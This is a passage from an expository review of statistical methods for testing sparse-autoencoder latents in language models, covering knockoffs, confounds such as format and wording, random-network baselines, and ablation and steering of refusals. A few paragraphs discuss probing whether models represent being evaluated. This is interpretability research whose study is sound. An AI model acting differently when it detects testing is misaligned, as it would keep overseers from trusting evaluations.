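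The unstable latents mattered less individually than the stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. But together, the directions of the unstable latents covered a similar region of activation space in each SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often divide the same region in different ways, rather than each learning random noise.

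In a search, a set of latents can therefore carry a reproducible difference even if none of its members is reproducible. Researchers can check this by repeating the search with an SAE trained from another seed and looking for matching latents. If there are none, they can still compare the regions that the selected latents cover. This instability differs from that in the GPT-2 audit, where the SAE stayed the same and the top latent changed with the prompts.

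### How knockoffs work

Candès and colleagues propose model-X knockoffs, which select features while controlling the FDR under the conditional null. The researcher creates a synthetic copy of every feature without using the labels. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged, so the copies have the same relationships with one another and with the other features as the originals do.

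Shuffling a latent's values between prompts would not produce a suitable copy. In the earlier example, a shuffled copy of B would lose B's correlation with A, so B could predict the labels better than its copy merely because it is correlated with A. A proper copy has the same correlation with A as B does, so this correlation gives B no systematic advantage.

If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the researcher can draw the copies for a prompt with feature values $X$ from

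$$\tilde X\mid X\sim N\!\left(X-X\Sigma^{-1}S,\;2S-S\Sigma^{-1}S\right).$$

Here $S$ is a diagonal matrix that the researcher chooses within limits set by $\Sigma$. Larger entries make the copies less similar to their originals, so real differences are easier to detect.

The next step is to fit one model to the originals and copies together. A common choice is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. If $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of a feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its copy, the statistic is

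$$W_j=\lvert\beta_j\rvert-\lvert\tilde\beta_j\rvert .$$

A large positive $W_j$ is evidence that the feature adds information. If a feature satisfies the conditional null, swapping it with its copy reverses the sign of $W_j$ but doesn't change the distribution of the data, so positive and negative values are equally likely. The number of features with $W_j\le-t$ therefore gives a cautious estimate of how many null features have $W_j\ge t$.

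The knockoff+ rule uses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q,$$

where $q$ is the target FDR and # means "the number of". Suppose 11 features have $W$ values of 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, −0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, and the target is 20%.

| Threshold $t$ | $W\ge t$ | $W\le-t$ | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
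| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 2 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

The rule gives 0.6 and selects seven features. Because the numerator is at least 1, a target of 10% requires at least ten selected features, so the method can't return a short list at a strict target.

Knockoffs need no p-values and no assumption about how the label depends on the features, but the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the features. Unlabelled data can help to estimate it, and such data are easy to get from a language model by running more prompts of the same kind.

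Candès and colleagues also describe a conditional randomization test, which gives each feature a p-value by repeatedly redrawing its values given those of all the other features. This is much slower, because with 512 latents and a Bonferroni correction, each latent needs at least 10,239 redraws. If every redraw requires a new model fit, that is more than five million fits in total.

### Knockoffs applied to SAE latents

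Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using latents from an SAE on one layer of Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents (out of 32,768) with the highest average activation, drew normally distributed copies and set a target FDR of 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it.

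Choosing latents by average activation is safe because it does not use the labels. Using copies drawn from a normal distribution is a more serious problem. Enkhbayar states that the approach makes no assumption of normality, but the FDR guarantee requires copies from the latents' true distribution. The third-ranked latent is zero on all but 5.2% of the inputs, whereas a normal copy is almost never exactly zero, so swapping the two would visibly change the table.

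Matching means and covariances also reproduces only linear relationships between latents. If a latent is redundant because it depends nonlinearly on the others, its copy lacks that dependence, so the latent may receive a larger coefficient than its copy even though it adds no information.

It is uncertain how much errors in the estimated feature distribution affect knockoffs on SAE latents. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the method tolerates small errors in that estimate. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) calls the need for a very good approximation "a very strong assumption". *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) studies when approximate knockoff copies, including normal ones, still control the FDR in large samples. A researcher could test a particular case by simulation, keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few chosen latents,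 running the procedure many times and counting the false selections.

An FDR target does not limit the share of false positives in any one list, so even perfect copies would not justify Enkhbayar's suggestion that researchers can report "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The copies are also random, so drawing them again could produce a somewhat different list from the same sentences.

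Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the examined latents are noise or spurious correlations. But a latent can go unselected because it is redundant, as B is, or because the test lacks power. The study used a simple construction that gives every copy the same entry in $S$. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction has very low power when there are many features.

The reported statistics suggest that more than 129 latents are informative. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive $W$ and 180 did not. If the copies were valid, null latents would be positive about as often as negative, so at most about 360 latents would be null and at least about 150 would add information about sentiment. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative values as a sign of misleading latents, although null latents should produce some negative values by chance.

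The Cohen's d of 1.79 for the difference in $W$ between selected and unselected latents adds little support, because the latents were selected based on $W$. Applying the same formula to random normal numbers, with the top quarter as the selected set, gives a d of about 2.7.

The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its own training data. According to a figure caption, the classifier used only the selected latents, but according to the main text, it used all 512 latents and their copies. If the main text is right, the model had 1,024 predictors for 4,096 sentences. An ordinary linear fit with that many unrelated predictors would correctly classify about 72% of its training sentences even if their labels were random. The L1 penalty should reduce this overfitting, but measuring by how much requires held-out sentences.

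### Sparse regression and a held-out test

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a simpler approach to correlated latents. They train an SAE on text embeddings, each of which summarises a whole text as one list of numbers, so they don't need to pool over tokens. They then use an L1-penalised regression to predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracted more clicks, from all the latents together. They adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents have nonzero coefficients.

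The penalty discourages redundancy because, once A is in the model, giving B a coefficient usually increases the penalty more than it improves the fit. But if two latents are nearly identical, a small change in the data can determine which one the regression keeps. The regression also does not by itself guarantee an error rate, so Movva and colleagues add a test on held-out texts.

For that test, one language model describes the concept behind each selected latent, and another marks which held-out texts contain it. A second regression includes all 20 sets of marks, with a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of the 60 concepts were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. The other 15 may have failed because the latents did not generalise or because the descriptions were inaccurate.

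Each significant concept for headlines separated the outcomes only weakly, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.58, but all 20 concepts together reached 0.69. Weak predictors can therefore be useful together, and requiring an AUROC of at least 0.6 for each concept would have removed all the significant ones.

This held-out test shows that a described concept adds information beyond the other 19 concepts. That is a narrower result than rejecting the conditional null used with knockoffs, which shows that a latent adds information beyond all the other latents. Researchers who want a result about latents can enter the latents' activations in the held-out regression instead.

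Reducing the number of latents first matters because ordinary regression p-values are unreliable when there are many features relative to the number of observations. In a simulation by Candès and colleagues with 500 observations and 200 features, about 17% to 19% of p-values for a null feature fell below 0.05, and up to 2.3% fell below 0.001. The problem should be much smaller with 20 latents and several hundred held-out prompts. For most searches, this approach seems safer than knockoffs with normal copies because it doesn't require modeling how thousands of mostly zero latents vary together.

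The regression can also include alternative explanations that are not latents. In a larger analysis of the speeches, Movva and colleagues found 33 significant concepts, 28 of which remained significant after they controlled for phrases already known to distinguish Republicans from Democrats. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) applies such controls during selection instead. In the running example, the researcher could control for prompt length, which would favour latents that predict harmfulness beyond what length explains.

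## Does a separating feature represent the concept that defines the groups?

A feature may separate two prompt groups without responding to the concept that defines them. For example, harmful and harmless requests can also differ in length, vocabulary, topic or format, and a feature that tracks any of these confounds will separate the groups.

Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful prompts are questions and 20 are instructions, while the harmless prompts have the opposite mix. A latent fires on 90% of questions and 10% of instructions, whether or not the request is harmful.

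| Format | Harmful prompts that activate it | Harmless prompts that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Instructions | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

The latent has an AUROC of 0.74 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, which easily passes Bonferroni correction for 16,384 latents. Its activations really differ between the groups, so it is a true discovery, and no correction for multiple testing will remove it. Adding prompts in the same proportions makes it more significant, and with 1,000 per group the p-value falls below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Held-out prompts from the same source will also show the difference, because they have the same imbalance.

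### What counts as representing a concept

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a two-part definition of representation from Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept in the input and manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the output. For example, a unit that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network could no longer solve addition problems.

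A separation test provides evidence only about the first condition, and only for the kinds of prompts in the two groups. Testing the second condition requires an intervention. Automatic labels don't help with the second condition either because, as Ronge and colleagues point out, they are based entirely on the texts that activate a latent, not on the latent's effect on the model's behaviour.

Whether a property counts as a confound depends on the claim. A latent that responds to questions could help to flag harmful requests in traffic where most harmful requests are questions, but it would not be evidence that the model recognises harm. Words such as "poison" are a less clear case, because they are part of how people express harmful requests. The researcher therefore has to decide which properties belong to the concept before choosing prompts that hold the others constant.

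### The GPT-2 audit and the word "keys"

One word in the prompts explained the strongest result in the GPT-2 audit. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated the 300 sentences by filling templates with randomly chosen names, places and objects. Each sentence described one person giving another an object, such as a drink, a book or the keys, and GPT-2 small had to name the recipient.

The top latent, number 17,491, had a mean activation about 56 times higher on the failures. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, labelled it as responding to references to cryptographic keys. Based on that label, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi initially wrote that the failures occurred because the word "keys" activates a representation of cryptography, which then interferes with the model's ability to find the right name.

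The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%) but only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). No other object had a failure rate above 16.2%. The latent was also active on 42 failures and 3 successes, so searching the prompts for "keys" would predict failure about as well as the latent does, without looking inside the model. The pooling rule probably helped this latent rank at the top, because the last three tokens of a prompt ending in "gave the keys to" include the object.

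Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then tested whether the latent caused the failures by subtracting its contribution from the model's activations at every token of the 45 prompts. If the latent had been responsible, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. A change of one answer is too small to show that the ablation did harm, but the result does rule out the simplest explanation, in which removing this one latent restores the model's performance. The cause could still involve several latents together or an earlier layer.

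The second control was the classifier comparison described earlier, in which the latents predicted failure no better than the raw activations. The third was five runs with different random seeds. The failure rate on prompts about keys stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but latent 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. The three latents that replaced it in first place were all among the original top five, whose d values ranged only from 2.78 to 2.93, so a slightly different sample could easily reorder them. The repeated runs couldn't reveal the confound because they all drew from the same eight objects.

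Removing the prompts about keys was more informative. Only 5 latents then passed Holm's correction, down from 146, and the largest d fell from 2.93 to 1.40. Fewer latents passed partly because the test had less power with only 19 failures left. If the groups had equal spreads, a latent would need a d of about 1.6 to pass in this smaller set, compared with about 0.8 in the full one. In the smaller set, 31 latents still had a d beyond 0.8, down from 105, but chance would produce about 20 if all the latents were normally distributed. Even the five significant latents may track other object words, because failure rates for the remaining seven objects ranged from 0% to 16.2%.

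The audit also found a latent that fits what researchers already believe about how GPT-2 performs this task. Latent 10,036 was more active on successes (d = −1.01). Its label concerned granting or offering something, and it responded most strongly to words such as "to", which ends the sentences in the task. However, the difference was no longer significant when the prompts about keys were removed. The label's plausibility is weak support for this interpretation, because the cryptography explanation was also plausible.

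### Latents for reasoning

Ma and colleagues tested many more latents for the same kind of error. Earlier studies had compared texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with other texts, then described the latents that differed most as reasoning features. Ma and colleagues made the same comparison with 1,000 texts per group, each cut to 64 tokens. The reasoning texts came from either solutions to hard mathematics problems or a general set of questions with explicit reasoning, and the others came from a large collection of web text. In their 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, the top 100 latents had an average d of 0.68 to 1.04. Eight more combinations used other models or other ways of ranking the latents.

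They called a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it met three criteria:

- It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- It does not activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Its activation stays stable when the wording or style of the reasoning changes but the logic does not.

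To test the second criterion, they found the tokens that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into non-reasoning texts. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, and used whichever had the largest effect. In the main combinations, 45% to 90% of the latents showed a significant increase in activation with a d of at least 0.2. Across all 22 combinations, the range was about 43% to 96%. Picking the best of eight methods inflates the effects somewhat, but with 500 texts per condition, the standard deviation of d from chance alone is only about 0.06, so few latents would reach 0.2 by chance.

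However, the threshold of 0.2 is low. The share of latents with a large effect (a d of at least 0.8) was 23% to 66% in the main combinations and only 1% or 2% for Gemma-2-2B. The headline range therefore includes both latents that a few words can strongly activate and latents that respond only slightly.

Ma and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples for up to 20 of the remaining latents in each combination. Gemini proposed a pattern that a latent might detect, wrote non-reasoning texts with that pattern, and paraphrased reasoning texts to avoid it. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent to more than half its maximum on the reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each type.

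Gemini classified none of the 248 latents examined in the main combinations as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. One latent seemed to respond to sentences that set out steps towards a goal, and it activated on travel advice that "tourists first need to traverse the dense jungle path". Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", including in instructions for packing china and ironing shirts.

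### Why an SAE might prefer a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical explanation for why SAE latents might follow words instead of reasoning. Suppose a reasoning text's activation vector is

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a component that varies randomly between texts across many other perpendicular directions. An SAE-like penalty of strength $\lambda$ on total activation shrinks every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero.

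For example, suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the varying component covers 400 directions, and $\lambda/2$ is 0.1. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.9, so it keeps 81% of its squared size. The varying component has the same total size, but each of its 400 coordinates is typically about 0.05. Most are below 0.1 and become zero, leaving about 1% of the component's squared size.

This calculation assumes that the cue is the only direction that reasoning texts share. If reasoning also had a consistent direction, the SAE could represent it as efficiently as the cue. The model therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning, but it is not evidence that reasoning lacks a consistent direction. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments.

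### How strong is the evidence against reasoning latents?

A defender could reply that the definition is too strict. A latent might distinguish reasoning from other text on 95% of ordinary examples and still fail when a capable language model searches for exceptions. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each type for each latent. Its success in finding exceptions shows that the latents are imperfect detectors, but not how often they are wrong on ordinary text. Applying the same procedure to latents for an uncontroversial concept, such as text in French, would help show whether any latent could pass.

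Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Planning a route through a jungle involves working out steps towards a goal, which some people would call reasoning. One paraphrase is about how patterns such as powers of ten make it simpler to multiply large numbers, but it doesn't work through a calculation, so a latent for reasoning could justifiably stay inactive on it.

A latent that responds to particular words could still represent reasoning. A word such as "therefore" is evidence that an argument is being made, so a latent that represents reasoning might respond to it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such words can be part of how people express reasoning. They also say that their results don't rule out latents that respond to both words and reasoning, or reasoning that is spread across many latents.

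The choice of texts may also have contributed to the result. Mathematics solutions differ from web text in topic, vocabulary and style, and any of these differences could have put a latent in the top 100. A latent that tracks reasoning more closely might have ranked too low to be tested. These points weaken the case that the SAEs contain no reasoning latents. But a large d still doesn't show that a latent represents reasoning, since latents that respond to ordinary planning phrases also had large values.

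### Randomly initialised networks

Another control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. This network has the trained model's architecture but has learned nothing, so its activations cannot contain a concept acquired through training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. The researcher chooses a measure of success, such as a classifier's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained model and for many random networks. The p-value formula is the same as for label permutation, with random networks in place of shuffles.

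Random networks are a demanding comparison because they preserve much of the information in the text. Each word still has its own random vector, so the activations depend on which words a prompt contains. A classifier can learn that certain vectors are more common in positive film reviews even when the network is untrained. The paper cites experiments by Conneau and colleagues in 2018 and by Hewitt and Manning in 2019, in which classifiers recovered linguistic information from randomised representations with surprisingly high accuracy.

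*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three new experiments that show how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. The first trained classifiers on the activations of each layer of BERT, an older language model, to label 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The classifiers did far better than guessing, but none significantly outperformed classifiers trained on the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only classifiers trained on the middle layers significantly outperformed those trained on the random copies.

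The third experiment used the activations of Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only their later layers were random. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, and the trained model's final layers explained significantly more than the random layers did. Much of the geographical information was therefore already in the word vectors, although the trained model's later layers also contributed some.

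A model may still contain the information even if it doesn't beat random networks. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a classifier can often read from the word vectors alone. The control measures what training adds, which may be little for a concept that depends mainly on individual words.

These experiments trained classifiers on all of a layer's activations, so they don't directly test single latents. For a latent search, the researcher would need to train a new SAE on each random network, because an SAE trained on the original model would not fit the new activations. The latents of the two SAEs would not correspond, so the researcher would have to compare overall results, such as the best AUROC or the number of discoveries. Testing neurons this way takes much less compute because it doesn't require an SAE.

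An automatic label can describe an SAE latent well even if the latent doesn't reflect anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. The two kinds of SAE had similar scores in many settings for how well automatic labels described their latents.

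A similar problem appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) discusses saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a network's weights and found that many methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which may explain why they looked convincing to people.

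### Random networks and shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels and randomising the network test different null hypotheses. Shuffling the labels tests whether the observed difference between the groups is larger than chance would produce. Randomising the network keeps the same prompts and labels, and tests whether the trained model separates the groups better than an untrained one.

The latent that fires on questions would pass a permutation test because its activations are related to the labels. A random network might separate the same groups equally well, since questions contain words such as "how" and "what". If it did, this control would show that the separation does not require a learned understanding of harm.

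Conversely, a trained model can beat random networks by chance. Suppose the labels are meaningless and each group has 20 prompts. If the trained model has 16,384 independent features, its best AUROC will typically be about 0.85. If a random network's features are so correlated that they behave like 100 independent ones, its best AUROC will be about 0.75. The trained model would look better even though there is no concept to find, and only label permutation would reveal this.

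Neither control rules out a confound that the model has learned to recognise. If the harmful prompts are mostly about medicine and the harmless ones are mostly about travel, a trained model may separate them far better than a random network, and the separation will also pass a permutation test. Ruling out topic as the explanation requires different prompts or a different comparison of the existing ones.

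### Testing within strata

If the researcher has recorded the confound, the simplest remedy is to compare prompts that have the same value of it. In the opening example, the latent fires on 90% of questions and 10% of instructions, whether they are harmful or harmless. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each format, so a rank-sum test stratified by format finds no difference.

This remedy costs power when the confound is unevenly distributed. The precision of a comparison depends on

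$$\frac{n_An_B}{n_A+n_B},$$

which is 50 for two groups of 100 prompts. Each format in the example has 80 prompts from one group and 20 from the other, which gives 16, or 32 for both formats together. The stratified test is therefore about as precise as an ordinary test with 64 prompts per group. If every harmful prompt were a question and every harmless one an instruction, the value would be zero, and no statistical method could distinguish harm from format.

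### Crossed designs

A crossed design avoids this loss by including every combination of the concept and the confound. The researcher could write 50 each of harmful questions, harmless questions, harmful instructions and harmless instructions. The total is still 200 prompts, but a comparison within formats now has the full precision of 50.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) applies this design to the claim that models represent whether someone is testing them. Researchers often train classifiers for this on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. The crossed design adds evaluation prompts in a casual format and deployment prompts in a benchmark format, so that a classifier can't rely on format alone. However, several of the combinations come from separate existing datasets, which may also differ in topic, and the design balances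 only format and purpose.

Checking each format separately is also useful, because the average AUROC can look respectable even when a latent separates the groups in only one format. For example, a latent with an AUROC of 0.9 for questions and 0.5 for instructions has an average of 0.7. A representation of harm should work in both formats, so this latent may be responding to a phrase that appears only in the harmful questions.

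### Matched pairs

Besides increasing power, matched pairs can control for many confounds at once, including some the researcher hasn't thought of. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. In each pair, the same task appears once as a user's request for help and once as part of a test. The pairs were meant for estimating one direction in activation space, and 16 may be enough for that, but a search over 16,384 latents requires at least 20 pairs for any latent to pass Bonferroni correction.

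Matching cannot control for the words that create the difference. If every harmful prompt mentions "my neighbour's door" and every harmless one "my own door", a latent for the word "neighbour" will pass the test. The pairs therefore need to express the concept in many ways, so that no single word or phrase distinguishes the groups.

Wording can have a large effect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines directions computed by subtracting a model's average activations under one prompt from those under another. Directions from different wordings of the same concept were much less similar than directions from the same wording on different halves of the data. Two published studies had reported opposite results on whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size, and changing the wording was enough to reproduce both.

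The same paper tested a direction that contained no information about evaluation. It still recovered much of each published score, because the surface form of the texts largely predicted their labels. The paper recommends reporting such a baseline, along with results for many prompts instead of one. For a search over single latents, a quick equivalent is to measure how well prompt length or individual words separate the groups. In the GPT-2 audit, this would have exposed the word "keys".

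### A second prompt set

The researcher can also test the selected latents on a second set of prompts with different confounds. If the first set consists of English questions from a forum, the second could consist of instructions that other people wrote in Spanish. A latent that follows the English word "how" will no longer separate the groups, but one that represents harm should still separate them. A new sample from the same source is not enough because it will usually contain the same confounds.

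Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 latents from each of their two reasoning datasets. For six combinations of model and layer, the two lists shared only 11 to 32 latents. A latent that appears on only one list may respond to something specific to that dataset, such as its mathematical content.

But even latents on both lists didn't necessarily represent reasoning. Gemini examined shared latents and found only confounds, including mathematical notation and formal connecting phrases. Both searches used the same web text as the non-reasoning group, so any property that distinguished this text from written explanations could have affected both lists. A second prompt set rules out only the confounds it doesn't share with the first, so the researcher should change the source of both groups.

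## Does a separating feature affect the model's output?

A feature can separate two groups of prompts without affecting the model's output, as the failed ablation in the GPT-2 audit illustrated. A latent that fires on harmful requests may help cause the model's refusals, or it may only occur alongside their actual cause. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the latent's contribution to the activations. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction $d$, changing the activations from $x$ to $x+cd$.

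### Why observed prompts are not enough

Guo and colleagues give an example with two neurons, $a$ and $b$, that have equal activations on every natural prompt. The model's output (for example, the log-probability of a refusal) depends only on $b$. A linear regression probe that predicts the output from $a$ alone has a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to $a$ will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the intervention changes $a$ without changing $b$.

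A search for separating features would not reveal the problem, because both neurons have the same AUROC, effect size and p-value. Neither adds information once the other is known, so a conditional test can't distinguish them either. The table shows four models that give the same output on every natural prompt, where both activations equal $x$.

| Output | Output on natural prompts | Effect of adding 1 to $a$ only |
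|---|---|---|
| $b$ | $x$ | 0 |
| $a$ | $x$ | 1 |
| $5a-4b$ | $x$ | 5 |
| $4b-3a$ | $x$ | −3 |

No statistic calculated from natural prompts can distinguish these models, or even show whether the effect is positive or negative.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Natural prompts show how the output varies along the directions in which their activations differ. If an intervention moves the activations in another direction, the data are compatible with an effect of any size unless the researcher makes further assumptions about the model. The proof covers rank tests, correlations, differences in group means and probes.

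In their own experiments, they compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, in sets of at most 11. Eleven prompts can differ along at most ten independent directions, while GPT-2 small represents each token with 768 numbers. For the median latent, more than 99.9% of the length of the steering edit was outside the directions observed in the prompts. Larger sets would cover more directions, so this figure partly reflects how small the sets were. But even if the prompts covered every direction, the effect measured for a single feature could include the effects of everything correlated with it.

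### Predicting an intervention from gradients

For a language model whose weights are available, researchers don't have to infer the effect from natural prompts. They can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. If a latent has activation $z_\tau$ on token $\tau$, and $g_\tau$ is the gradient at that token, the predicted effect of ablating the latent is

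$$-\sum_\tau z_\tau\,(d\cdot g_\tau).$$

For example, suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on one token and 1 on another, and the output's slopes along its direction are 0.1 and −0.3 at those tokens. Ablating the latent should then change the output by about −(2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3) = 0.1. The latent's attribution is the average of this prediction over many prompts. One backward pass per prompt, which developers also use in training, gives the gradients at all tokens and therefore a prediction for every latent.

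Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference between association and effect with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. The researchers ranked latents by a measure of importance based on observed activations and outputs. Ablating the top latent changed the probability to 35.3%, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 40.3%, although the second edit was a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. They chose this example after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

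### How well did the predictions work?

The main experiment used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE at one layer of each model. Its eleven tasks included naming capitals, adding numbers and completing sentences with the right name. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 to measure the latents' effects on the log-probability of the correct answer.

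One experiment ablated selected latents one at a time and compared the effects with predictions from the gradient and from a probe. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in only 17% to 35%.

The probe scored worse than guessing largely because the study counted each prediction of zero effect as a wrong sign. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted zero for any latent that was inactive there.

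Probes that used averages over all tokens largely avoided this problem but still gave poor predictions. The sign of the predicted effect differed from that of the attribution for 16% to 54% of latents, and the attribution was typically about 6% to 30% as large as the predicted effect. This is a fairer test of probes, although it compares their predictions with attributions instead of actual ablations.

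The gradient predicted the sign of an ablation's effect better than its size. Within tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged about 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

The gradient approximation also predicted the effects of very small steering edits almost perfectly, as a gradient should. It remained useful when the added amount equalled a latent's highest observed activation. At five times that amount, the effects of 65% to 74% of the latents in the main selection differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. Researchers who plan to steer strongly therefore need to test the intervention at the strength they will use.

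### Choosing latents by rank test or attribution

Guo and colleagues also asked which selection method finds latents with larger effects. For each task, their rank test compared the third of prompts where the correct answer's probability was highest with the third where it was lowest, rather than two labelled groups such as harmful and harmless requests. They ran a Mann-Whitney test on each latent's average activation and kept up to ten latents with the largest statistics, without a significance threshold. The importance measure from the Turkish example was the only selection method in the study that used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

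The attribution method chose the same number of latents as the rank test, selecting the set with the largest predicted combined effect. Both methods used the same training prompts, and the researchers then ablated each set on held-out prompts. The attribution sets had larger average effects than the rank-test sets in all 28 combinations of model and task. The mean advantage was 0.93 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 2.12. Much of it came from Gemma-2-9B, where the advantage was about 2.0, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the other models.

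They designed this comparison before running it, but after seeing the study's aggregate results. The comparison also favours attribution in two ways. Attribution selects latents for the size of their effect, which is what the comparison measures. It also selects latents whose effects add up, while the rank test ignores the direction of each difference and so may select latents whose effects cancel out. A rank test that kept only latents with differences in one direction might have done better.

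Attribution's advantage over other methods was less certain. In 24 of the 28 combinations, it did better than selecting features by the difference in group means, but the result was not significant after correction for the five comparisons. The 95% interval for its advantage over the study's own importance measure included zero.

### Latents that did change refusals

Latents chosen because they separate prompt groups can strongly affect the model's output. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that distinguish entities a model knows about from those it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

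They scored each latent by subtracting the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones, or the reverse. They chose the latent whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, to avoid one that worked only for, say, films. They also excluded latents that activated on more than 2% of random tokens.

They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the direction of the "unknown entity" latent raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four entity types. In one example, it made the model refuse to give even LeBron James's birthplace. Adding the "known entity" direction reduced refusals only slightly. As a control, they steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

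The steering edits were about twice as large as the model's activations at those layers, so they show that the direction can produce refusals but not that it normally does. The researchers also changed the model's weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown entity" direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction when it refuses. Results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

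### A latent that separated but did not steer

In the 2026 workshop abstract *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained for reasoning. The best latent distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it did not affect refusal calibration, which presumably means refusing when the model doesn't know the answer and answering when it does.

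This result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Ferrando and colleagues, because the two studies measured different outcomes. A latent that makes the model more likely to refuse every question would raise the refusal rate without making the refusals more appropriate. The studies also used different models and SAEs, and the abstract does not give the steering strength.

Ablating 200 latents together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than expected from random sets of the same size, but it made the answers worse, according to a language model that checked them. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. Vicentino concludes that the ablation causes the model to make things up and does not improve its calibration. The result is hard to interpret because, even before the ablation, the model was wrong about most entities that counted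 as known. Still, it shows why researchers need to check how the output changed, as well as whether the change was larger than chance.

### Activation patterns and output effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), distinguish latents that capture patterns in the input from latents that have a recognisable effect on the output. Their output score measures whether strengthening a latent promotes the tokens expected from its direction. They find these expected tokens by applying the model's final step, which converts activations into token scores, directly to that direction.

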